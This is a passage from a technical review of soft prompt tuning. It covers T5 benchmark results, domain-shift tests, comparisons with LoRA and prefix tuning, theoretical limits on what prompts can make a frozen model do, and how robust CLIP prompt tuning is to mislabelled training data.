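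The score of 90.5 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose when to stop training using the same development sets they report scores on. Three of these sets have only about 50 to 100 items. But an error of about a point wouldn't change the finding that the gap closes, since that finding is based on a trend across five model sizes and each result averages three training runs.

Combining soft prompts also takes little storage. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each task and combined their answers by vote, which raised the average score from 90.5 to 91.3. Doing the same with full fine-tuning would require five copies of the model, at 42 gigabytes each.

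The largest model was also the least sensitive to the training setup. The researchers tried soft prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most sizes of T5 needed more than one vector to do well, and going beyond 20 brought only small gains. The largest model, with 11 billion weights, got strong results with a single vector, or 4,096 trained numbers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, training this vector took about 21 minutes, while training 100 vectors took nearly four hours. Using more than 100 vectors made the larger models slightly worse.

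### Label words in the soft prompt

Lester and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the initial values of P. They drew random numbers, copied the vectors of randomly chosen common tokens, or copied the vectors of the task's label words. For the film reviews, the third method would copy the vectors for "positive" and "negative" into two of the places in P, then fill the rest with the vectors of common tokens. If a label had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

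Initializing the soft prompt from the label words worked best. This made a large difference in the smaller models, but at 11 billion weights all three initialization methods did equally well. Lester and colleagues had expected label words to help by steering the model towards the allowed answers. The failures of the T5 models without language-model adaptation suggest that keeping a model to those answers is difficult.

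After training, they compared each vector p in the soft prompt with the vector v of every token in the vocabulary, using cosine similarity:

cos(p, v) = p · v / (|p| |v|).

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. When a vector had started as a label word, that word was often still among its nearest neighbours after training. This is weak evidence that the label is useful in the prompt, since the vector may not have moved far. The evidence is stronger for vectors that started as random numbers, because label words also turned up near these after training, though spread over several vectors. Lester and colleagues infer that the model learns to store the possible answers in the soft prompt.

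That would fit Liu's later finding that models treat the labels in a written prompt as a list of possible answers. But a vector that is close to a word may not have the same effect as the word. A more direct test would be to remove the vectors nearest to the labels and see whether the model stops giving allowed answers.

Other neighbours seemed to reflect the subject of the data. Soft prompts for BoolQ were often close to "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science. But the sequences of neighbouring words made little sense as a whole. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, still say that people can't read soft prompts directly. They found that the geometric arrangement of the vectors correlates with accuracy, but this doesn't show what any vector means.

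Starting a soft prompt from label words does not always work well. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, used soft prompts of one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, find objects in specialised images. Over nine datasets, the model averaged 8.9 on a 100-point detection score with no soft prompt, 9.0 with vectors that started from class names, and 12.4 with vectors that started from a blank space.

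The result may differ from T5's because the written query already listed the class names, so repeating them added nothing. Another test in the same study supports this explanation. When the query omitted the class name, but not when it included it, the trained vectors ended up close to the model's representations of image regions showing the object. A soft prompt may therefore store the labels mainly when the rest of the input leaves them out.

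### Training on Wikipedia and testing on textbooks

To test soft prompts under domain shift, Lester and colleagues trained them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested them without further training on six other question-answering datasets. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. Each score is the mean of three training runs, followed by the standard deviation.

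| Test data | Source of texts | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (no shift) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | biomedical articles | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | English exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
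| DuoRC | film plots | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

Models that do better on SQuAD usually do better on other datasets too. The two methods performed equally well on SQuAD, so SQuAD performance can't explain any difference between them on other datasets.

Soft prompts scored higher on four of the six datasets. Their average advantage was 2.0 points, but without TextbookQA they scored 0.1 points lower on average. The gain on TextbookQA is much too large to be due to chance across three training runs, while the losses on DuoRC and DROP are small enough that they could be. The gain on BioASQ was consistent between runs but amounts to about 18 questions out of 1,500.

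Lester and colleagues suggest that soft prompts help more when the shift is larger, and point out that DROP comes from Wikipedia, like SQuAD. The other datasets don't fit this pattern well. Film plots are not much like encyclopedia articles, yet the soft prompt did worse than full fine-tuning on them. If we measure a shift by how many points full fine-tuning loses, RACE has the second-largest shift in the table, and the soft prompt gained less than a point there.

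A second experiment used two datasets for detecting paraphrases. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled by whether they are duplicates. MRPC contains pairs of sentences from news articles, labeled by whether they mean the same thing. The researchers trained on each dataset and tested on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
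| QQP | MRPC | accuracy | 73.1 | 76.3 |
| QQP | MRPC | F1 | 81.2 | 84.3 |
| MRPC | QQP | accuracy | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| MRPC | QQP | F1 | 70.9 | 69.7 |

The soft prompt was clearly better than full fine-tuning only when trained on QQP and tested on MRPC. Even then, neither method transferred very well, since about 68% of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases and a model could get that accuracy by always answering yes. In the other direction, the soft prompt's accuracy was half a point higher than full fine-tuning's, but its F1 was 1.2 points lower. QQP has about 100 times as many training pairs as MRPC, so full fine-tuning on it may have had more opportunity to adapt to the peculiarities of Quora questions.

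### Do frozen weights explain the gains?

Lester and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind. Full fine-tuning can change a model's general knowledge of language to fit accidental patterns in the training data, such as a word that often occurs near the right answer in SQuAD but not in other datasets. Prompt tuning can't change the model's weights, so it has less capacity to memorise such patterns.

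This is plausible, but the experiments don't measure memorisation. They also can't separate the effect of freezing the weights from the effect of training very few numbers, because prompt tuning does both. In the SuperGLUE comparison, the fully fine-tuned models also started from the original T5, without the prompt-tuned models' additional training on ordinary text. If the domain-shift tests used the same baseline, that training may account for part of the gain.

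Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence on the question in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They evaluated more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including all six datasets from the 2021 paper. Using the fully fine-tuned models, they fitted a trend that predicts scores on the other datasets from SQuAD scores. They counted a method as more robust only if its models scored above this trend.

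The methods they tested included prefix tuning, adapters (small trained layers inserted between frozen ones) and LoRA, which trains a compact correction to the weights. All three keep the original weights frozen, yet none was noticeably more robust than full fine-tuning, so freezing the weights is not enough to make a model robust. Awadalla and colleagues didn't test prompt tuning, which trains far fewer values than these methods usually do, so training very few values could still help.

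A smaller study of a different task gives that idea some support. *Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning Makes Generalized and Calibrated Neural Text Retrievers* (2022) trained models to find passages that answer a question. On SQuAD, which was not in the training data, several kinds of soft prompt did substantially better than full fine-tuning. So did BitFit, which trains only the constants added at each layer. Because BitFit changes some of the model's own weights, its success is easier to attribute to training few values than to freezing the model.

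The amount of training may also matter. In-context learning, which trains no parameters, was among the most robust methods in the study by Awadalla and colleagues. The best fully fine-tuned model beat the best in-context learner by more than 10 points on SQuAD but did about equally well on the other datasets. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-style models on SQuAD, raising the number of examples from 16 to 1,024 made the models less robust.

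The claim about domain shift has had little direct testing since. The review *From Weights to Activations* (April 2026) listed robustness to domain shift as a strength of soft prompts and cited only the 2021 paper. The domain-shift tests all changed the texts but kept the meaning of the labels the same, so they provide no evidence about soft prompts trained on wrong labels or moved to a different task.

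### Soft prompts and LoRA on newer models

When developers adapt a model today, they mostly use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. With r = 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, a developer can merge BA into W, so the model runs as fast as before. A soft prompt, by contrast, stays in the input and makes every request longer.

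LoRA also gives a developer more control over how much the model can learn. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that LoRA can modify the feed-forward layers, which many researchers think store much of a model's factual knowledge, while prompt and prefix tuning usually don't adapt these layers directly. A developer who needs more capacity can raise the rank r, whereas lengthening a soft prompt soon stops helping. There are also theoretical limits to what a soft prompt can make a frozen model do.

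*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) classed LoRA as the standard method and prompt tuning as a niche one, weaker on complex tasks. A comparison in *LoRA-PAR* (2025) supports this. Llama-2 with 7 billion weights solved 13.3% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K set before any adaptation. After two passes through the training data, it solved 26.3% with prompt tuning, 26.8% with P-tuning, 30.0% with prefix tuning and 31.9% with LoRA. The model dates from 2023, and the paper aimed to improve LoRA, so its soft prompts may not have been tuned as carefully as possible.

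Prefix tuning has had more mixed results. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that it did worse than LoRA on three classification benchmarks, and reports that few people now use it. But *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) found that it beat LoRA by as much as 4 to 6% when models such as Llama 3.1 8B were trained on English and tested in other languages. That study set LoRA's rank to 4 so that both methods trained the same number of parameters, and a higher rank might have narrowed the gap. Still, a change of language is a kind of domain shift, so methods that act through the input may have an advantage there that ordinary benchmarks don't measure.

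Comparisons like these depend on the training settings. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) tests seven methods on 27 datasets with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All seven use the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. That rate is 0.00005, while the Qwen study trained its soft prompts at 0.005 with the same type of optimiser. A rate that suits LoRA could leave a soft prompt almost unchanged. The ranking also depends on the scoring method. Belanec and colleagues combine accuracy with penalties for trained parameters, memory and computation, and LoRA comes first when they reduce the penalty for trained parameters.

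Prompt tuning trains few parameters but still takes a lot of computation, because backpropagation has to pass through the entire model and the added vectors lengthen the input. *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, a 2023 guide that Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues extended in 2024, lists this heavy computation among its unexpected findings.

Recent work offers less evidence on how prompt tuning compares with full fine-tuning. Neither *PEFT-Bench*, which covers seven methods, nor the GSM8K comparison includes full fine-tuning, and *From Weights to Activations* again relies on the 2021 paper for its claim that prompt tuning performs comparably. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library of these methods, warns in *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* that training fewer parameters may not match full fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues found that the two performed equally with T5 on SuperGLUE,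 but it would be risky to assume the same for a current model on a harder task.

Soft prompts look most competitive when there is very little data. In the study of Qwen3-VL-8B, with ten labelled images for each of 20 specialised domains, soft prompts and the best of six LoRA settings both averaged 14.2 on the detection score. The soft prompts trained about 7,000 parameters, while LoRA trained 174.6 million. These are single runs, and scores varied by 20 to 28% between repeated runs. The researchers also chose the soft prompt length separately for each domain but reported one LoRA setting for all 20, which favours the soft prompts. When the query included written instructions, LoRA reached 14.8.

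The study presents the lack of forgetting as an advantage of soft prompts. The LoRA setting that tied with them lost 35% of the original model's score on general questions about images. But the researchers left LoRA's changes in place for those questions and removed the soft prompt. A developer who keeps LoRA's matrices separate from the model can remove them too, and Hugging Face lists fast switching between such add-ons as a benefit of these methods in general.

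The researchers also tried ten demonstrations per task with a model that controls a robot in a simulated kitchen. For these tasks they had to add trained vectors to the part of the model that produces the movements, because vectors in the text and image input alone had failed on the first task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | No adaptation | Soft prompt | LoRA (two versions) |
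|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object to a cabinet | 5.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 and 26.7 |
| Turn on a tap | 5.0 | 31.7 | 21.7 and 26.7 |
| Open a drawer | 30.0 | 21.7 | 66.7 and 78.3 |

On the two tasks that the model could barely do, the soft prompt did roughly as well as LoRA. On the drawer task, which the model could already do fairly often, the soft prompt made it worse. The soft prompt had fitted its ten demonstrations well, so the researchers think that it replaced a working skill with a narrower one. Stopping the training early raised the success rate to 45%, which was better than no adaptation but far below LoRA.

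## The coin-flip experiment on the limits of soft prompts

When a soft prompt does poorly on a dataset, its score doesn't show whether better training would have helped or whether no soft prompt could do the task. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, avoided this problem in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* by using coin flips, for which the best possible prediction can be calculated exactly. They asked which tasks a prompt can make a frozen model perform optimally, worked out part of the answer from probability theory, and tested it on small networks.

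### A prompt as evidence about the task

Their argument starts from the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Suppose a model trains on sequences from many tasks. For each sequence, someone draws a task τ at random and generates the sequence from it, but the model sees only the sequence. It has to predict each item from the ones before it, and it loses more the less probability it gave to the item that came next. The predictor with the lowest average loss is

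P(next | context) = Σ over τ of P(next | context, τ) · P(τ | context),

where P(τ | context) is proportional to P(context | τ) · P(τ).

This predictor makes one prediction for each task and averages them, giving more weight to tasks that were common in training and that fit the context well. Any other predictor has a higher average loss, so a flexible enough network with enough training should come close to this one without being programmed to.

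A prompt can only act as extra context, shifting how much weight the predictor gives each task. It can't change how common the tasks were in training or what each one predicts. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a long enough prompt of ordinary tokens can make an ideal predictor nearly optimal for any single task that had some weight in training. This isn't guaranteed for a mixture of several tasks, or for a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in training.

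Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* that the formula is exact only for an idealised network with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect training. They found it accurate enough to be useful in small transformers trained on coin flips and a similar random process. They chose prompts of 6 or 50 tokens by calculating how each would shift the task weights, without running the transformer during the search. In some settings this worked much better than a standard search that runs the transformer at every step, but on coin flips the standard search did as well or better.

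### Six flips for a coin with a bias of 0.2

In the main experiment, every task is a coin, and its bias is the probability of heads. The training coins have biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k heads in L flips, the ideal predictor's weight on a bias θ is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, and averaging over all biases gives

P(heads) = (k + 1)/(L + 2).

With no flips, the predicted probability of heads is 1/2. Suppose the target is a single coin with a bias of 0.2. The best predictor for this coin gives 0.2 every time, regardless of earlier flips. A prompt of six ordinary tokens is a made-up record of six flips, so it can produce only predictions that are multiples of 1/8. The nearest to 0.2 are 0.125, from a record with no heads, and 0.25, from a record with one.

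A prompt also has to make the predictor confident. After three tails, the predicted probability of heads is exactly 1/5, but a single head then raises it to 1/3. For several prompts, the table shows how much more total loss an ideal predictor would have over the next 50 flips than someone who knew the bias. These losses are calculated from the formula, not measured experimentally.

| Prompt | First prediction | Prediction after one more head | Extra loss over 50 flips |
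|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.1 bits |
| 3 flips, no heads | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.1 bits |
| 6 flips, no heads | 0.125 | 0.22 | 1.3 bits |
| 6 flips, 1 head | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.8 bits |
| 98 flips, 19 heads | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 bits |

The six flips with one head give a less accurate first prediction than the three tails, but they do better overall because later flips then change the predictions less. A long enough prompt can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

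### Two coins that no record of flips can describe

The second target is a mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Each sequence uses one of them, chosen with equal probability. The best predictor's probability of heads is 0.5 at first, 0.68 after one head, and 0.79 after four heads in five flips, when the coin is almost certainly the 0.8 one. After the same five flips, the predictor trained on all biases is only at 0.71, because it also gives weight to biases such as 0.6 and 0.7.

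To match the best predictor, a prompt would have to put half the weight near 0.2, half near 0.8 and almost none in between. But θᵏ(1 − θ)ᴸ⁻ᵏ has only one peak, at k/L, and longer prompts make it narrower. Three heads and three tails give the right first prediction, 0.5, but they do it by suggesting a fair coin rather than an even chance of either biased one. By the same calculation as before, they raise the loss over 50 flips from 2.1 bits to 2.8. The best predictor's loss is about 1 bit, which comes from not knowing at the start which coin is being flipped.

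This limit depends on the training tasks. If the only training coins had biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both biases equally likely, so the predictor would remain a mixture of the two. Genewein and colleagues also consider a theoretical predictor that gives some weight to every computable process. A prompt can make it imitate any of them, but the prompt may have to be extremely long.

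### What the networks did

Genewein and colleagues trained two networks on sequences of 100 flips from random coins. One was a transformer with one attention layer. The other was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal memory. The researchers then adapted both networks to each target with 256,000 sequences of 50 flips and tested them on sequences of up to 200 flips. They ran each adaptation ten times.

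The researchers tried all 64 possible prompts of six ordinary tokens, each either heads or tails. They also trained soft prompts of six vectors with 128 numbers each. Two intermediate kinds of prompt, also trained, replaced each flip with a blend of heads and tails or with an arbitrary pair of numbers. For comparison, the researchers trained all of the network's weights, only its input or output layers, or, in the transformer, LoRA matrices.

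| Starting network and target | Ordinary tokens | Soft prompt | Training weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, one coin (0.2) | Not optimal | Optimal in both networks | Most methods did very well |
| Trained, two-coin mixture | Not optimal | Better than no prompt, but not optimal | Optimal with all weights, and with LoRA in the transformer |
| Untrained, two-coin mixture or random coins | Ineffective | Close to optimal in the transformer, little effect in the LSTM | LoRA very effective in the transformer |

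On the single coin, a six-vector soft prompt succeeded where six ordinary tokens failed. The soft prompt put the network into internal states that no real sequence of flips produces, yet the predictions stayed good well beyond the 50 flips used in training. Soft prompts fell short on the mixture, and lengthening them to 25 vectors helped only slightly.

The derivation for the mixture covers only ordinary tokens. A soft prompt isn't a record of flips, so it could in principle do something else. The experiment shows that training did not find a good enough soft prompt for these two networks, but it does not prove that none exists.

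The untrained transformer is harder to explain with the Bayesian account. It had random weights and no training tasks to choose among, but a soft prompt still made it a nearly optimal predictor of random coins up to the 50 flips used in tuning, after which its performance fell quickly. Soft prompts can evidently exploit the internal workings of a particular network as well as change how it weights tasks.

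### How a prefix changes attention

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyses prefix tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer. Any soft prompt can be rewritten as such a prefix, so a limit on prefix tuning also applies to soft prompts.

In an attention layer, each position divides its attention among all the positions it can see. Suppose a word gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another. If an added prefix vector takes half of the total, the two words get 30% and 15%. The prefix has reduced both shares, but the ratio is still two to one. If a is the share that goes to the prefix, t is the layer's original output and b is a fixed vector that depends only on the prefix, the new output is

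t′ = a·b + (1 − a)·t.

The prefix pulls every output towards b. The input affects the strength of the pull, but not its direction. Full fine-tuning can change which words attend to which.

The same formula suggests how a soft prompt could beat six ordinary tokens on the single coin. Imagine a simplified layer that attends equally to every flip and counts heads as 1 and tails as 0. If a prefix vector has the value v and gets c times as much attention as a flip, the output after k heads in n flips is

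(c·v + k)/(c + n).

With c = 2 and v = 1/2, this is the ideal rule for random coins. With v = 0.2 and a very large c, the output stays near 0.2 for hundreds of flips, as though the prefix were a record of thousands of flips. An untrained attention layer may also spread its attention fairly evenly, which could explain why a soft prompt worked there. But no choice of c and v gives the mixture's predictions. If c is set so that one head gives 0.68, four heads in five flips give only 0.72, not 0.79. To match the mixture, the layers after attention would have to reshape the output, which a frozen network may be unable to do. This is a sketch of a possible mechanism, which Genewein and colleagues did not test.

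Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers to test the restriction in practice. A model with one attention layer learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a tuned prefix instead, its accuracy was 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

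A second model was trained on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so the model was right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix for each task raised its accuracy to between 90 and 98%. A deeper model trained on the same tasks could also learn to sort in ascending order and then add one, with 93% accuracy. But it scored 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a four-layer model, LoRA learned this counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained values scored 0%.

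Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out and combine existing skills but may not teach a task that requires new attention patterns. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a prompt selects from tasks the model already knows. The restriction on attention is strict only within a single layer, because a prefix in one layer changes the next layer's input and so can change its attention.

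*PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes how much the restriction matters. In its experiments on large language models, prefixes changed attention patterns considerably but still performed badly, so the paper attributes the poor performance to something else. This result is consistent with the formula, since a long prefix can take much of the attention without changing how the rest is divided, but it weakens the case for blaming fixed attention whenever a prefix fails in a large model.

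### Theorems for built and given models

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves two results that seem to conflict, that soft prompts can do almost anything and that they can fail on two examples. The positive theorem is about a transformer built for the purpose. For any chosen accuracy, there is a transformer that can approximate every function in a broad class, given a suitable soft prompt for each. The class consists of functions whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input. The transformer in effect contains all these functions, and the prompt selects one.

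Petrov and colleagues built something similar on a smaller scale. If a model has a vocabulary of ten tokens and answers each with one token, there are 10¹⁰ possible sets of answers. One ordinary prompt token can select at most ten of these sets, but in their transformer a single soft vector can select any of them. The vector works as a lookup table, so the transformer doesn't need a new attention pattern. They constructed the transformer's weights specifically to make this possible, whereas language models learn their weights in training.

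The negative theorem by Wang and colleagues shows that, for a given one-layer transformer, no soft prompt of any length can fit a certain pair of examples. They construct two inputs, [x₁, x₀] and [x₂, x₀], that end in the same token, and specify a different output for that token in each. Because x₀ is the same, a soft prompt pushes its output in the same direction both times, but they choose the examples so that the two outputs require incompatible directions. The proof assumes that the attention matrices have full rank (they don't discard any dimension of the input), that the feed-forward layer can produce the required outputs, and that the vectors have enough dimensions for the construction.

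In a test with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while training the feed-forward layer, fully or with LoRA, reduced it almost to zero. Wang and colleagues also prove that some sets of n examples require at least n prompt vectors in a one-layer model. Their bound on the number of parameters LoRA needs grows at the same rate, so this doesn't prove that LoRA needs fewer parameters.

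The two-example theorem doesn't extend to models with many layers. For those, Wang and colleagues show only that if every layer changes its input gently enough, two different inputs can never produce the same output, so no soft prompt of limited size can fit data that requires them to. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove a more general limit, assuming that the vectors have bounded size. In any given transformer, the number of input–output pairs that a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length, and it has a fixed maximum however long the prompt is. They also calculate that one earlier proof of what soft prompts can do would need a prompt size of more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to store two short pairs.

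In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts made of ordinary tokens. They prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers accurately. This holds when one prompt must serve all the questions, the answers can be any length, and the prompt's length is at most a fixed power of the answers' length.

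| Result | Model | Prompt | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: approximates any function in a class | Built for the purpose | Soft | Limited rate of change, chosen accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues: cannot fit two examples | Given, one layer | Soft, any length | Full-rank attention, restricted feed-forward layer |
| Petrov and colleagues: cannot change relative attention | Given | Prefix, soft or ordinary | Within one layer, for the same inputs |
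| Meyer and colleagues: limited storage | Given | Soft or ordinary | Vectors of bounded size |
| Yu and colleagues: cannot produce every set of answers | Any | Ordinary tokens | Unlimited answer length, limited prompt length |

The results are compatible. Some transformer can do almost anything with the right soft prompt, but a developer's transformer may not be able to. The theorem by Yu and colleagues is also consistent with the claim that ordinary tokens can select any single training task, because the theorem concerns producing all possible answers, including ones that fit no training task.

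### What this implies for flipped labels

None of these papers tests flipped labels, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Labelling reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped is a single task. If a model's training gave that rule any weight, a long enough prompt could make the ideal predictor follow it. It seems likely that a large language model's training did give it some weight, because the training text includes contexts such as medical tests, where "positive" is often bad news.

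Suppose a model considers the ordinary meaning of the labels 1,000 times as likely as the reversed meaning, and expects one label in ten to be wrong under either. Each flipped demonstration is nine times as likely under the reversed meaning, so after n of them the odds favouring that meaning are 9ⁿ/1,000. The ordinary meaning is still slightly more likely after three demonstrations, but after four the reversed meaning is more than six times as likely. The models that Kossen and colleagues tested fell short of this ideal, because they were still less certain with flipped labels than with ordinary ones after many more demonstrations.

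A soft prompt might do better than demonstrations, as it did with the single coin. A constant push towards "negative" would not be enough, because the model has to reverse its answers, not just favour one of them. Whether a soft prompt can make it do so depends on how the later layers respond. Classification prompts often end in the same token, such as a colon after "Label", but the two-example theorem doesn't settle the question, because flipped reviews don't necessarily require incompatible pushes and language models have many layers. The theorem on ordinary tokens relies on long answers, so it doesn't rule out a prompt that swaps two one-word labels.

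Petrov and colleagues mostly used toy problems and leave open how far the limits they found apply to models with large-scale pretraining. Genewein and colleagues say that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can make a large model depart from the Bayesian ideal, though they expect better models to come closer to it. Nobody knows the full mixture of tasks such a model was trained on, so it is also hard to tell which tasks are new to it.

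They still expect soft prompts to beat ordinary tokens in the largest models, given enough data. But their setup may have exaggerated the advantage over other trained prompts, because the coin networks had two tokens and 128-dimensional vectors, whereas a large language model usually has far more tokens than dimensions.

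## Training on wrong labels and misleading instructions

A soft prompt needs no demonstrations, but people still have to label the data that trains it, and some of those labels will be wrong. Most of the evidence on the effect of wrong labels comes from work with images, particularly on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, found that soft prompts lose much less accuracy from wrong labels than other ways of adapting CLIP do. They also found that a soft prompt trained on bad enough data can leave CLIP worse than it was before.

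### A soft prompt for CLIP

CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a piece of text. To classify a picture of a dog, a user writes "A photo of a beagle", "A photo of a boxer" and so on, and CLIP picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. If f is the image vector and tᵢ is the text vector for class i, the probability of that class is

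Pr(i | image) = exp(cos(f, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, tⱼ)/τ),

where τ is a constant that CLIP learned in its original training.

In this study, prompt tuning replaces the words "A photo of a" with 16 trained vectors, shared by all classes, and keeps the class name after them. Training adjusts these vectors to make the given labels more probable, while both encoders stay frozen. In CLIP the class names are part of the text encoder's input, whereas T5 produced the label as output.

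Wu and colleagues trained on 16 images per class and replaced 12.5, 25 or 50% of the training labels with other classes chosen at random, but kept the test labels correct. They compared the soft prompt with three methods that train more of the model or a separate classifier, and with two that train the vectors of the class names. The table gives the average of the paper's accuracy results for seven datasets, which cover pets, flowers, food, aircraft, textures, human actions and general objects.

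| What the training changes | No wrong labels | 12.5% wrong | 25% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt only | 72.9 | 68.5 | 65.4 | 57.9 |
| Class names only | 72.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 | 43.3 |
| Soft prompt and class names | 72.7 | 63.3 | 56.1 | 40.9 |
| Whole text encoder | 73.4 | 62.8 | 53.9 | 37.2 |
| Classifier that starts from CLIP's text vectors | 72.1 | 62.8 | 54.0 | 37.5 |
| Classifier that starts from random numbers | 65.1 | 55.8 | 48.0 | 31.5 |

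Five of the six methods are within about a point of each other when the labels are correct, but the soft prompt is at least 14 points ahead of the rest when half the labels are wrong.

A soft prompt trained with half the labels wrong still left CLIP less accurate than handwritten prompts with no training, which averaged 62.4% on the same seven datasets. On the pet breeds, accuracy fell below the untrained level with only one label in eight wrong (84.6%, against 85.8% without training).

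The noise rates for these datasets are also less severe than they sound. If a task has 100 classes and half the labels are wrong at random, the right label is still 99 times as common as any particular wrong one. In a two-label task such as classifying film reviews, the labels would carry no information at the same noise rate.

The size of the soft prompt's advantage also depends on the method it is compared with. With half the labels wrong, the soft prompt averaged 61.1% on four of the datasets, while the classifier in the last row of the table averaged 31.7%. Another classifier in the same study, also trained on CLIP's image vectors, averaged 46.3%.

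Random errors may be less harmful than human ones, because people confuse similar things. Wu and colleagues therefore also gave each mislabelled image the wrong class to which CLIP assigned the highest probability. With half the labels wrong in this way, the soft prompt's average on the four datasets fell by a further 2.3 points, and the better classifier's by 4.4.

### Fixed class names and prior knowledge

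Wu and colleagues propose two causes. One is that the class names stay fixed. The shared vectors can change how CLIP matches images to all the classes at once, but they can't easily move "beagle" towards a few boxers mislabelled as beagles. The second and third rows of the table support this explanation. Letting training change the class names as well made little difference with correct labels, but it lowered accuracy from 57.9% to about 41 or 43% when half the labels were wrong.

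Training the class names changes two things at once in this comparison. It gives each class its own vectors to adjust, and it increases the total number of trained vectors, since these datasets have between 37 and about 100 classes. The number of shared vectors seems to matter less. Wu and colleagues tried soft prompts of several lengths, and all of them beat an ordinary classifier, though the best length varied with the dataset.

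The other proposed cause is CLIP's strong prior knowledge of how images and words go together. At every noise rate, the classifier that started from CLIP's text vectors did better than the one that started from random numbers. But its lead was 7 points with correct labels and 6 with half of them wrong, so starting from the text vectors raised accuracy but did little to stop the decline. Freezing the text encoder did far more to limit it. When training could change the whole encoder, CLIP started with the same knowledge but lost it while training on the wrong labels.

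During training, Wu and colleagues measured the gradient, which indicates how much an example would change the parameters being trained. In each pass through the data, they compared the gradients from 64 correctly labelled images with those from 64 mislabelled ones. The mislabelled images had relatively less influence on a soft prompt than on a classifier.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, seem to find the opposite, that mislabelled images produce disproportionately large gradients in prompt tuning. They measured the gradient at CLIP's output scores, whereas Wu and colleagues measured it at the trained vectors and compared it with a classifier's. Both findings can be true if a wrong label produces a large gradient at the output but the frozen encoder and fixed class names limit how the soft prompt can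 change in response.

Prompt tuning does respond to wrong labels if it trains for long enough. In *NLPrompt*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) used a setup very similar to the earlier study's but made 200 passes through the data instead of 50. With half the labels wrong, ordinary prompt tuning scored 47.0% on the pet breeds, compared with 73.1% in the earlier study. It also scored more than 10 points lower on textures and actions, but about the same on flowers and general objects. The two studies may differ in other ways, but neural networks usually learn the pattern that fits most examples first and the exceptions later, so part of the robustness in the earlier study may come from stopping early.

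### Loss functions that discount unlikely labels

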